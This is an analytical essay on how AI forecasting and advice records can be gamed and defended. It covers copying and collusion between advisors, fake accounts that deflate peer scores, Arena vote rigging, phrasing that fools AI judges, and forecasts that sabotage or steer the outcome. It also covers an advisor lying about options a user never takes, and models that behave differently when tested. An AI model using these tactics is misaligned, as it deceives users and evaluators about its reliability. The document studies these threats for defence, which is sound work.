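This is possible because an average benefits from disagreement. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the standard identity, which holds for every question whatever the outcome:

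squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.10, an advisor's is 0.11, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Each forecast is then 10 points from their average, so the averaged forecast has a Brier score of 0.105 (the mean of the two scores) minus 0.01 (the square of 0.10), or 0.095, which is better than either alone. A pure copier always gives the market's forecast, so averaging the two changes nothing.

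A record could therefore show how much averaging in each advisor's forecasts improves the accuracy of the market price. The keeper would have to fix the weights before the outcomes are known. If it chose the best weights afterward, no advisor could appear to make the market price less accurate, because any advisor that did would get a weight of zero.

### Bots that can read their rivals' forecasts

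Advisors can copy one another, as well as copying the market. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots from an AI forecasting tournament. Each bot posts its forecast and reasoning as a comment under the question, where other participants can read them. Two builders said they reviewed rivals' comments, and one of them took ideas from the comments. None described a bot that copied a rival's forecast, but a bot that answers late could do so if earlier comments are visible.

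Copying the average of several rivals' forecasts would work better than copying one rival. If the forecasts are typically 15 percentage points from their average, then by the identity above, the average has a Brier score 0.0225 better than the typical rival's. An advisor could gain this advantage without doing any research, by averaging the forecasts in the comments.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that people could get decent scores by always copying its Community Prediction, the combined forecast of its users. Metaculus therefore hides this forecast at first on many tournament questions. The hidden period can count for half or even all of a forecaster's coverage, and anyone who waits to copy the forecast loses that coverage.

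Five of the builders Dhawka and colleagues interviewed had used a community forecast as a starting point until the platform stopped giving it to bots. Some also used prices from Kalshi and Polymarket, though one found this difficult because the exchanges' questions rarely matched the tournament's exactly.

### Sealed answers and the right price to compare with

Sealed submission, such as commit-reveal, prevents advisors from copying rivals. Advisors can still copy a public market price, so the record keeper also needs to score them against that price. An advisor who copies it will then show no edge over the market.

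The keeper must choose carefully which market price to compare advisors with. If ForecastBench used the price it shows entrants, an advisor that looked up the newer price would appear to beat the market by about 0.008, a large part of the 0.01 to 0.03 margin that Foresight Arena's designers expect from good advisors. If it used the newer price, an advisor without search tools would look worse than the market for repeating the only price it had. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price on its main leaderboard because the entries there have tools.

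A live record could avoid this problem by storing the market price when each answer arrives. Dominus also recommends marking the copier's score on the leaderboard, so readers can see which entries add something beyond copying. For questions with no market, such as whether the commuter's own line will strike, the keeper could use a cheap standard bot's forecast instead.

The market price is a less independent standard if the people who set it are copying AI forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for a similar effect on 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards what language models would have predicted, but the study could explain this by both sets of forecasts tending towards the true outcome. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as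 the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. AI systems have also become much better forecasters since then, which gives people more reason to copy them.

### How two advisors can gain by agreeing

Copying needs only one dishonest operator, but two operators can also agree to misreport. Suppose one advisor believes an event has a 30% chance and another believes 70%. If both are honest, their Brier scores add up to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, whether or not the event happens. If both report 50%, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Their combined score improves by 0.08 even though neither has learned anything about the event.

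On any single question, one of the two advisors scores worse than it would have with an honest report. If the event happens, the advisor that believed 70% gets 0.25 instead of 0.09. When the scores determine prize money, the operator whose advisor gained can compensate the other. If it pays the other operator what 0.20 points are worth, each ends up 0.04 points better off than with an honest report. With a public record, the operators don't need such payments, because if their advisors are equally accurate over many questions like this one, each advisor's average improves from 0.29 to 0.25.

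The logarithmic score has the same weakness. In this example, the combined penalty falls from 1.56 to 1.39. In 2011, SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter proved that under any strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters who disagree can coordinate their reports to raise their total reward whatever happens (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020, *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*). Chun and Shachter called this "arbitrage", by analogy with a riskless profit in finance. Many rules that score forecasters against one another also allow it.

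Colluders can gain from any shared report within a range. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three forecasters who believe 40%, 50% and 90%. They gain under the Brier score by all reporting the same number, anywhere from about 55% to 64%. Colluders also have little reason to deceive one another. Chun (2011), in *Strictly proper mechanisms with cooperating players*, shows that under simple assumptions and Brier-type scoring, each member does best to share their beliefs honestly if the others do.

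Sharing information is often good forecasting practice. Metaculus lets its Pros discuss questions, and a customer who wants one good answer should probably prefer the average of the advisors' forecasts. Sharing does harm when a record presents the answers as independent. Readers then can't see which advisor knew more, and three identical forecasts look like strong agreement even though the advisors disagreed. Freeman and colleagues add that a hidden intermediary could collect forecasts from several people, submit the average for all of them, and keep the extra reward.

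### Scoring rules that resist collusion

Researchers have found several ways to remove the gain from collusion, but most of them make the scores much less useful as a public record.

The simplest defence against collusion is to pay for correct calls. Freeman and colleagues proved that a proper rule based only on each forecaster's own answer is safe from arbitrage only if it offers at most two different deals. One example pays $1 to forecasters who say 50% or more if the event happens, and $1 to everyone else if it doesn't. The advisors at 30% and 70% together earn exactly $1 either way. If both say 50%, they earn $2 or nothing, so they have no guaranteed gain. But like any count of correct calls, this rule doesn't reflect how confident the forecasters were.

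Another option is to give every advisor the score of the median forecast. Colluders who move the median improve that score if one outcome happens but worsen it if the other does. But because all advisors get the same score, the record can't show which one is best. Freeman and colleagues combine the two rules by adding a small payment based on the median to the payment for correct calls. This gives advisors some reason to state their exact beliefs, but those on the same side of 50% still get equal scores.

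Freeman and colleagues also designed a strictly proper rule that blocks arbitrage if forecasters must avoid extreme probabilities. A group's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' forecasts. Raising that sum increases the payment if the event happens and reduces it if it doesn't, so the group can't gain in both cases. But Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach roughly $10 trillion with five forecasters limited to between 10% and 90%. The organiser can scale the payments down, but forecasters whose answers average close to 50% would then have almost no reason to be accurate. The rule can also pay a forecaster who was badly wrong more than one who was right, which would make no sense on a leaderboard.

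Neyman and Roughgarden found the first strictly proper rule that blocks arbitrage without restricting the forecasts. Apart from a small adjustment term, each of the m forecasters receives:

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast

The subtraction cancels the gain from averaging, but it also makes a forecaster's score depend far more on its rivals' results than on its own. With ten forecasters, the multiplier is 81. If the others' average forecast improves by 0.01 on the Brier scale, a forecaster loses as much as if its own forecast had become 0.81 worse.

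The rule blocks only gains that are certain, so colluders can still raise their expected reward. Suppose three forecasters all believe an event has a 50% chance. If they all report 100% instead, each worsens its own score but benefits much more from the others' bad forecasts. On Neyman and Roughgarden's scale, where scores run from −1 to 1, each expects to gain 1.5.

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes pairing forecasters at random after they answer and paying each one its own score minus its partner's. Two colluders paired with each other gain nothing, because their payments add up to zero. Edwards concludes that the method rules out even expected gains, but the proof covers only this case. If each colluder is paired with an outsider, the advisors at 30% and 70% still gain 0.08 by both reporting 50%. With ten forecasters, this happens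 eight times out of nine, so their average gain is about 0.07.

A sponsor could pay prizes under one of the collusion-resistant rules and also publish ordinary Brier scores. But if customers choose advisors by Brier score, operators can still gain by averaging their forecasts with each other.

### Sabotaging a peer score

An operator can also raise its main advisor's peer score by adding a colluding account that forecasts badly, because a peer score depends on how well the other forecasters on the same question did.

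Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the main advisor and one honest forecaster both say so. Each has a peer score of zero. The operator now adds a second account that says 20%. Under the formula that Metaculus uses, the main advisor's score becomes:

100 × (ln p − ½ ln p − ½ ln f) = 50 × ln(p/f)

Here p is the probability of the actual outcome in the two honest answers, and f is its probability in the false answer. The main advisor scores 50 × ln(0.8/0.2) = +69 if the event happens and −69 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.8 × 69 − 0.2 × 69, or about 42 points. The honest forecaster has the same expected score, and the false account's is about −83.

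A false account helps every honest forecaster on a question equally, so the main advisor gains no points relative to a close rival that gave the same answer. The operator therefore uses the false account only on questions that the main advisor answers and the rival skips. Over 100 such questions, each with one other honest forecaster as in the example, the main advisor would gain about 4,200 points on the rival.

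The table assumes that every honest forecaster says 80%. The attack is weaker when more people answer, but the operator can add accounts or make the false answers more extreme. Metaculus allows probabilities as low as 0.1%.

| Other forecasters | False accounts among them | False report | Main advisor's expected gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 42 |
| 50 | 1 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 17 |
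| 50 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 |

For comparison, the top ten bots in FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament averaged between 13 and 19 points per question.

If everyone must answer every question, false accounts raise every honest advisor's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change, but they still inflate the average score that an operator can advertise. Comparing each forecast with the median of the others protects against a few false accounts. If 49 honest forecasters say 80%, for example, one false report doesn't move the median. Metaculus used a score of this kind before it began switching to peer scores in late 2023. Scoring advisors on their edge over the market avoids the problem completely, unless the operator can also move the market price.

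A keeper could look for accounts that are very inaccurate and mostly answer the same questions as one advisor. An operator could hide this pattern by having the false account answer other questions well. Identity checks make the attack harder because the operator needs a second account that the keeper can't link to the first.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Advisors can give similar answers without any agreement between their operators. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 language models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this similarity would arise even between unrelated models, because some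 wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. If that pattern holds for forecasting, the most accurate advisors are also the most likely to be wrong on the same questions.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost like a single forecaster. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated errors, three models with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

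That probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Two forecasters who say 50% for every flip of a fair coin have an error correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. Spiro suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as causes but doesn't test them.

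Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic measured how this similarity affects combined forecasts. They tried every permitted way of averaging five forecasts from a pool of five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini were nearly interchangeable, and leaving out either lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4, only the third most accurate model on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the others'. The sample is small and the researchers give no error bands, so the ranking of these contributions is more reliable than their size.

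The commuter might ask three advisors about the strike and hear 80% from each. If all three run on the same model, she has learned little more than the first one told her. A record could list the model behind each advisor and show how closely the advisors' past forecasts agree.

### What detection can tell apart

Two advisors with nearly identical forecasts may have the same owner or a secret agreement. They may also be copying the market, using the same model, or reading the same news. In the tournament that Dhawka and colleagues studied, builders started from the same template, which had their bots use the same news service by default.

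A keeper can check for market copying by subtracting the market price from each forecast and comparing the differences. If two advisors often depart from the price in the same direction and by the same amount, the price alone doesn't explain their similarity. If both use the same language model, the keeper can then run that model with a standard prompt. If the advisors' forecasts resemble each other much more than either's resemble the standard model's, the advisors probably share something else, such as research, instructions or an owner.

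Experiments test for copying more clearly than comparisons of old forecasts do. The keeper could show a market price or a rival's forecast on a random half of the questions and hide it on the other half. If an advisor's answers are closer to that number when it is shown, the display influenced them. ForecastBench's paired runs work in a similar way. However, an advisor with web access could look up a hidden market price, so the test works best with information that only the keeper has.

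Searching for identical answers catches only careless colluders. The advisors at 30% and 70% in the example each gain an average of 0.04 by reporting 50%. If each then moves its report up or down by one percentage point at random, it loses only 0.0001 of that gain on average, and the two reports often differ.

Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on only 97%. Chance can't plausibly explain the Google and Writer match, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell whether one model was built from the other, both came from a common source, or someone made a mistake in collecting the data.

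To find out why two advisors are near-duplicates, a keeper would need evidence from the operators, such as code, logs and contracts with model suppliers. The keeper can warn readers about the duplication without this evidence, but should have it before disqualifying anyone for collusion.

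## Who decides what was right, and advice that changes the outcome

An advisor's score is only as reliable as the answers used to check its advice. Depending on the record, those answers come from users' votes, another AI system, or whoever settles a prediction market. An operator may find it easier to influence these sources than to improve its advisor. Some advisors can also influence the events they predict.

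### False votes on Chatbot Arena

Arena keeps models anonymous so that voters can't favour one, but in 2025 two groups of researchers found that voters could often identify the models from their answers.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models from the leaderboard then called Chatbot Arena. With well-chosen prompts, a simple program that counts the words in an answer could tell whether it came from a particular model, with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models.

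The researchers then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes for one model whenever the program recognises it and otherwise doesn't vote. The table shows how much work some of the moves took.

| Move | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st place | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th place | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

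The attacker sends far more prompts than votes because a given model appears in only about one in 65 comparisons. Huang and colleagues write that moving a high-ranked model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as a model that needed 1,236 votes to move from fourth to third.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models also affects the scores of the others. An attacker can therefore help a model by voting against a rival just ahead of it, whichever model the rival is matched against.

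Min and colleagues added 20,000 false votes to a similar set of 1.7 million. Voting only on comparisons that included the promoted model raised its rank by an average of four places, while voting on every comparison raised it by about ten. They report that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but the ten-place gains required all 20,000. The promoted models were mostly small, older ones, and the simulations assumed that the attacker knew every model's name. In a smaller test with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess the names, the average gain was three to five places.

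Both groups worked with copies of the data and left the live leaderboard alone. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the real rankings.

More recent models are still recognisable from their answers. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a language model to spot answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Given two answers to the same Arena prompt, one of them from the target model, it picked the target's answer 91% to 100% of the time. Counting words was right 71% to 89% of the time. An attacker on Arena has a harder task, because usually neither answer comes from the target.

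### Moving a rank with honest votes

An operator may not need false votes at all. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, published in November, tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models:

- False votes. Adding up to 10,000 raised models by as many as 20 places.
- Skewed prompts. Adding up to 10,000 comparisons in the language that suited a model best raised it by as many as 15 places, and 500 were enough to move some models. Every one of these votes can be sincere.
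- Extra entries. Adding ten copies of another model raised the promoted one by as many as 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. If model A usually beats C, and C usually beats B, then copies of C help A overtake B.

Combining extra entries with skewed prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

The number of false votes needed to move up a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. In this dataset, rising two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, or about 2,000. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be about 100,000. Arena's separate leaderboards for code and search are much closer in size to the dataset Fleisig and colleagues tested, so they are easier to manipulate.

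Small changes affect rankings most when models have similar scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few votes could change which model ranked first on Arena and on leaderboards for vision, web design and search.

### What raises the cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without defences, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. Defences add a cost for each account and each prompt. If Arena allowed 100 prompts per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. If each account needed a $1 phone number, the attacker would pay about $2,000, which is trivial for an AI company.

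Refusing to count repeated prompts would do much more, because the attacker would have to prepare the recognition program for each new prompt. At about $2.20 per prompt, the same move would cost roughly $450,000. But this would hardly hinder a company promoting its own model, which has easier ways to recognise its own answers.

Arena can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught attackers who voted at random on comparisons that didn't involve their model, but not those who copied the public ranking. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger alterations catch more copiers but make the public ranking less accurate.

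Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Their best attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter, which would also discard honest votes for unlikely winners.

To counter skewed prompts, Fleisig and colleagues recommend sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a flood of questions in Hungarian can't dominate the score. Against extra entries, they suggest giving more weight to wins by strong models, an idea that comes from elections. Kiribati has used a points system similar to Arena's, and political scientists have documented tactical nominations there. Nauru gives lower-ranked candidates much less weight, and the same tactics seem far less effective there. With this weighting, the largest gain from extra entries in the Arena data fell from 15 places to eight, but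 the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

Arena already had bot detection and rate limits when the 2025 studies appeared, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. It now publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, and says anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can rerun the calculation, but they can't check for false votes among those Arena keeps private.

### Answers that fool an AI judge

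Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model to judge answers instead. A record of factual claims would probably need a model judge too, and Forethought's design for reliability tracking relies on one.

Min and colleagues note that AI judges may be biased towards longer answers, or towards an answer because of its position. They also cite a 2024 study in which Xiaosen Zheng and others cheated an AI judge by submitting the same meaningless reply to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular automatic benchmark. Zheng's group worded the reply to confuse the judge, and it achieved a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for length.

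That reply may not work on a newer judge, but the newer judge could still have unpublished weaknesses. An operator with access to the same model can look for them privately by testing thousands of phrasings and keeping those it scores highest.

An advisor that learns to phrase false claims so that the judge accepts them is cheating in a less obvious way than one that gives a meaningless reply, and it could do more damage. Suppose a judge marks 95% of true claims as true and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones. An honest advisor whose claims are true 90% of the time gets a published accuracy of 86%. A second advisor is right only 80% of the time, but its phrasing gets half of its false claims accepted, so its published accuracy is also 86%.

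People can expose the difference by rechecking a sample of the claims that the judge accepted. About 12% of the second advisor's accepted claims are false, compared with 0.6% of the honest advisor's, so a person who rechecked 100 from each would expect to find about 12 errors from the second advisor and at most one or two from the honest one. The sample has to be random and secret until the advisors have answered. A keeper can also test its judge before each round by sending it blank answers and polished nonsense.

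### Disputed outcomes on prediction markets

Forecasts avoid many of these problems because events usually have a clear outcome. When the outcome is unclear, somebody still has to decide whether the forecast was right, and on a prediction market a lot of money can depend on that decision.

Polymarket has settled most of its markets through a system called UMA. Anyone who proposes or challenges an outcome has to put down a deposit, and holders of UMA's digital token vote on lasting disputes. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens, and voters on the losing side lose a small part of theirs. This gives voters a reason to vote the way they expect the majority to, which usually means voting for the true outcome but doesn't have to. Voters may also have bets on the outcome they are judging.

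In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The market resolved "yes", although the two countries didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Some users accused a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its clarification of the question but refused to give refunds.

Another dispute was over the meaning of "suit". A market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear one before July 2025 drew more than $200 million in trades. In June he appeared at a NATO summit in an outfit that many news outlets called a suit, but the market resolved "no".

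A record that takes its outcomes from Polymarket, as Foresight Arena does, copies these decisions. If an advisor had given the minerals deal a 5% chance, its Brier score on that question would have been 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. Over 350 questions, that decision would worsen its average score by about 0.0026. Over 50 questions, it would worsen the average by 0.018, enough to erase a good advisor's edge over the market.

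UMA's voters could still manipulate Foresight Arena's record, even if Nechepurenko and Shuvalov are right when they write, "No curator can manipulate resolution."

Regular settlement errors would also change what an honest advisor should report. If a market settles 2% of its questions wrongly, in either direction, an advisor that is 99% sure of an event should forecast about 97%, because the question will resolve "yes" only about 97% of the time. An advisor that studies how token holders vote could outscore one that knows more about the world.

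A keeper could decide disputed questions itself and publish its evidence, but then readers would have to trust the keeper. It could also leave disputed questions out of the record, but then an operator could dispute a question its advisor was about to get wrong and have it removed at the cost of a deposit. Publishing the scores both with and without disputed questions would make this visible. Clear wording prevents more disputes than any of these rules, although it can't stop people from pressuring the source of the answer, as the bettors who threatened journalists did.

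### Forecasters who can change the event

The standard argument for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters cannot affect what they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that nobody involved "can influence the predicted event".

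Suppose a software company asks an engineer whether a product will ship on time. The engineer believes there is an 80% chance, so an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.16. But the engineer could instead forecast 0%, quietly delay the work, and get a perfect score of 0. An AI system that helps write the software could do the same.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules never reward this kind of harm. A simple one subtracts the Brier score and adds one point if the product ships on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still gives the best expected score. An honest engineer who leaves the project alone now expects 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 points, while the saboteur gets 0. Whatever probability p of on-time shipping the engineer has reported, shipping on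 time earns 2p more points than shipping late, so delaying the product never raises the engineer's score.

This protection is expensive when there are many forecasters, because each might be able to do harm alone and so needs a bonus. Shi and colleagues proved that with n forecasters, the worst-case cost is on the order of n times that of a scheme without the protection.

The bonus also doesn't discourage sabotage in a public ranking. If the product ships on time, every forecaster gets the same extra point, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. An operator that cares only about beating its rivals still gains from sabotage. The best protection is to leave out questions that an operator can easily influence, such as whether its own company will release a product by a given date.

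### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can by itself change the event it predicts. Suppose the commuter's advisor publicly puts the chance of a train strike at 80%, and the rail company responds with a better offer. The drivers call off the strike, and the advisor gets a poor score of 0.64 even though its warning was useful.

Other forecasts help to bring about what they predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The higher the forecast, the more readers withdraw. If the AI reports a probability p, the chance of a bank run becomes:

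p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are self-fulfilling, meaning that the chance of a run after publication exactly matches the AI's forecast. The table shows the expected Brier score for several forecasts, calculated with the formula.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
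| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, even though that forecast is slightly inaccurate and makes a run very likely. An AI that insisted on accuracy would avoid 100%, but the Brier score would give it no reason to choose 10%, which leaves the bank fairly safe, over 90%, which probably ruins it.

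Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast isn't self-fulfilling. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, an honest forecast between the extremes is almost never the best one. A slight exaggeration by itself lowers the expected score very little, so if it also makes the event a little more certain, the expected score rises overall.

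The effect is small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. Suppose an event has an 80% chance if the advisor forecasts 80%, and each ten points added to the forecast raise that chance by one point. The best-scoring forecast is about 84%, which raises the true chance to 80.4% and improves the expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.159. A typical commuter's advisor has even less influence, but an AI system that millions of people consult about their savings could have much more.

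For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the exaggeration as small as the record keeper likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules must penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, so they would be hard to use. When there are three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the exaggeration that small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) used a model that includes audits and found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation on yes-or-no questions.

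Changing how an advisor learns may work better than changing the score. If developers train an AI to match outcomes as though its own forecasts had no effect on them, it tends towards a self-fulfilling forecast. A prediction market does too if no single trader has much influence. In the bank example, though, the forecast might still settle on 90%.

A simpler option is for the record keeper to seal forecasts until the event is over. A forecast that nobody has read can't cause a bank run. Sealing gives a clean measurement of accuracy, but only for the test, because the advisor's customers still read the forecasts it gives them and act on them.

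### The option nobody tried

Recommendations always affect what people do, since that is their purpose. Nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out, and an advisor can take advantage of this.

Suppose the commuter can take an express train with a 60% chance of arriving on time or a slow train with a 5% chance. Her advisor forecasts both, she takes whichever looks better, and the record scores only the forecast for the train she takes. If the advisor is honest, she takes the express, and the advisor expects a Brier score of 0.24. If it falsely claims that the express has no chance of being on time, she takes the slow train, and the advisor expects a score of 0.0475. The lie makes the advisor look five times as accurate and leaves her with a 95% chance of being late. The false forecast is never scored because she didn't take the express.

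Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes this as a basic conflict of interest. An advisor that aims for accuracy has a reason to steer people towards options with predictable results, whether or not those results are good.

Rewarding an advisor for improving on earlier forecasts doesn't solve the problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who has to hire one of two software developers. Earlier forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A new expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because its forecast for B added nothing new. If it falsely claims B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A. The expert is then paid for its better forecast of A, and the manager ends up with the worse developer.

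### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues found a way to make honesty the advisor's best strategy. The decision maker must give every option a nonzero probability, choose at random according to those probabilities, and divide the advisor's score by the probability of the chosen option.

Suppose the commuter takes the train that looks better on 90% of days and the other on 10%. If she takes the less likely train, the record multiplies that day's score by ten. The multiplication exactly makes up for how rarely it happens. With a chance d of taking a train and an expected Brier score B for that train's forecast, the train contributes:

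d × (B ÷ d) = B

The advisor's expected total is therefore the sum of its scores for both trains, however often she takes each one. Honest forecasts give 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Claiming that the express has no chance raises the express score from 0.24 to 0.6 and the total to 0.6475. Steering her to the slow train no longer helps the advisor, because the days when she still takes the express count so heavily.

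Chen and colleagues also proved that any method of this kind needs the randomness. If the commuter never takes a certain train, two advisors who disagree only about that train must expect the same score from any given report. The scoring rule then can't give each of them a strict incentive to report its own belief.

The drawback is that she sometimes deliberately takes the worse train. She can do so less often, but then the scores become noisier. The table shows this trade-off for an honest advisor, treating days as independent. The last column gives the number of days needed to measure the advisor's average score with a standard error of 0.02.

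| Share of days on the slow train | Overall chance of being on time | Typical variation in a day's score | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 0.36 | about 330 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.63 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 2.01 | about 10,100 |

At 1%, she is hardly ever late because of the test, but she would need almost 28 years of daily journeys to measure one advisor. A single wrong forecast about the slow train could also add as much as 100 points to the advisor's total, whereas an ordinary Brier score can't exceed 1. Many users could share the testing, though each would have to accept some bad journeys.

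Paying advisors by this method has a similar drawback. If a forecast could earn up to $50 before the adjustment, and the sponsor can pay at most $1,000, each option needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit.

The method also depends on the manager's promise to follow the random draw, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues point out that a manager who has just learned which developer is faster will want to hire that one, whichever one the draw picks. If the advisor expects the manager to ignore the draw, it has a reason to lie again. Most people would rightly refuse to follow the draw when choosing a medical treatment or investing a family's savings.

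### Ways to avoid most of the bad choices

Choosing at random does little harm when the options are nearly equal. If one train had a 60% chance of being on time and another had 58%, a coin flip would lower the commuter's chance of an on-time train by only one percentage point compared with picking the better one. A keeper could ask users to take part only in close decisions. But the record would then cover only choices where good advice matters least, and the advisor would help decide which choices count as close.

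The commuter could also stop asking for forecasts and ask only which train to take. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) proved in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a single advisor can then be given an incentive to name the best option without the commuter ever choosing at random. This works for a broad class of preferences, including wanting the best average result. In the simplest version, the advisor earns a point whenever the commuter arrives on time. If its expected score is 0.6 for recommending the express and 0.05 for recommending the slow train, it recommends the express.

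Such points are a good incentive but a poor public record, because an advisor whose users live on a reliable line would earn more points than a better advisor whose users don't. The record's keeper would have to compare advisors on similar users, ideally by assigning users to advisors at random. This is much easier to justify than assigning users to trains at random, because every user still gets a recommendation that an advisor considers best.

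Hudson's solution is to make two advisors compete. Each gets its own score minus its rival's score on the option that the user takes. If the two are equally well informed and honest, both expect a score of zero whichever train the commuter takes, so neither gains by steering her towards the predictable one. An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), adds a limited form of random choice: the user picks one advisor at random and takes the option that it rates best. This gives advisors a reason to be honest about relevant options that the user doesn't take, and nobody has to try a catastrophic option just to keep them honest.

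The competition works less well if one advisor knows much more than its rival about a particular option. The better-informed advisor can then expect a lead only if the user chooses that option, so it faces the same temptation as the expert in the hiring example. Two advisors built on the same language model would have similar knowledge, but they could also make the same mistake about the express, and their scores would not reveal it.

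## Whether the system with the record is the one giving advice

A public record helps a user only if the advisor they consult behaves like the one that earned the record. An operator can submit one system for scoring and sell another, or change its product after the scoring ends. An advisor may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Even without changing the system, an operator can have it answer honestly for years and then lie once a lie would be profitable enough.

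### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Arena's leaderboard. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The experimental model's answers were long, expressive and full of emojis, but people who tried the Maverick that Meta released to the public soon noticed that its answers were plainer and shorter.

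In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted on his blog, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to test the public version. Meta replied that it had never hidden the experimental model, and the model's name did include "experimental". Meta's executives denied any misconduct.

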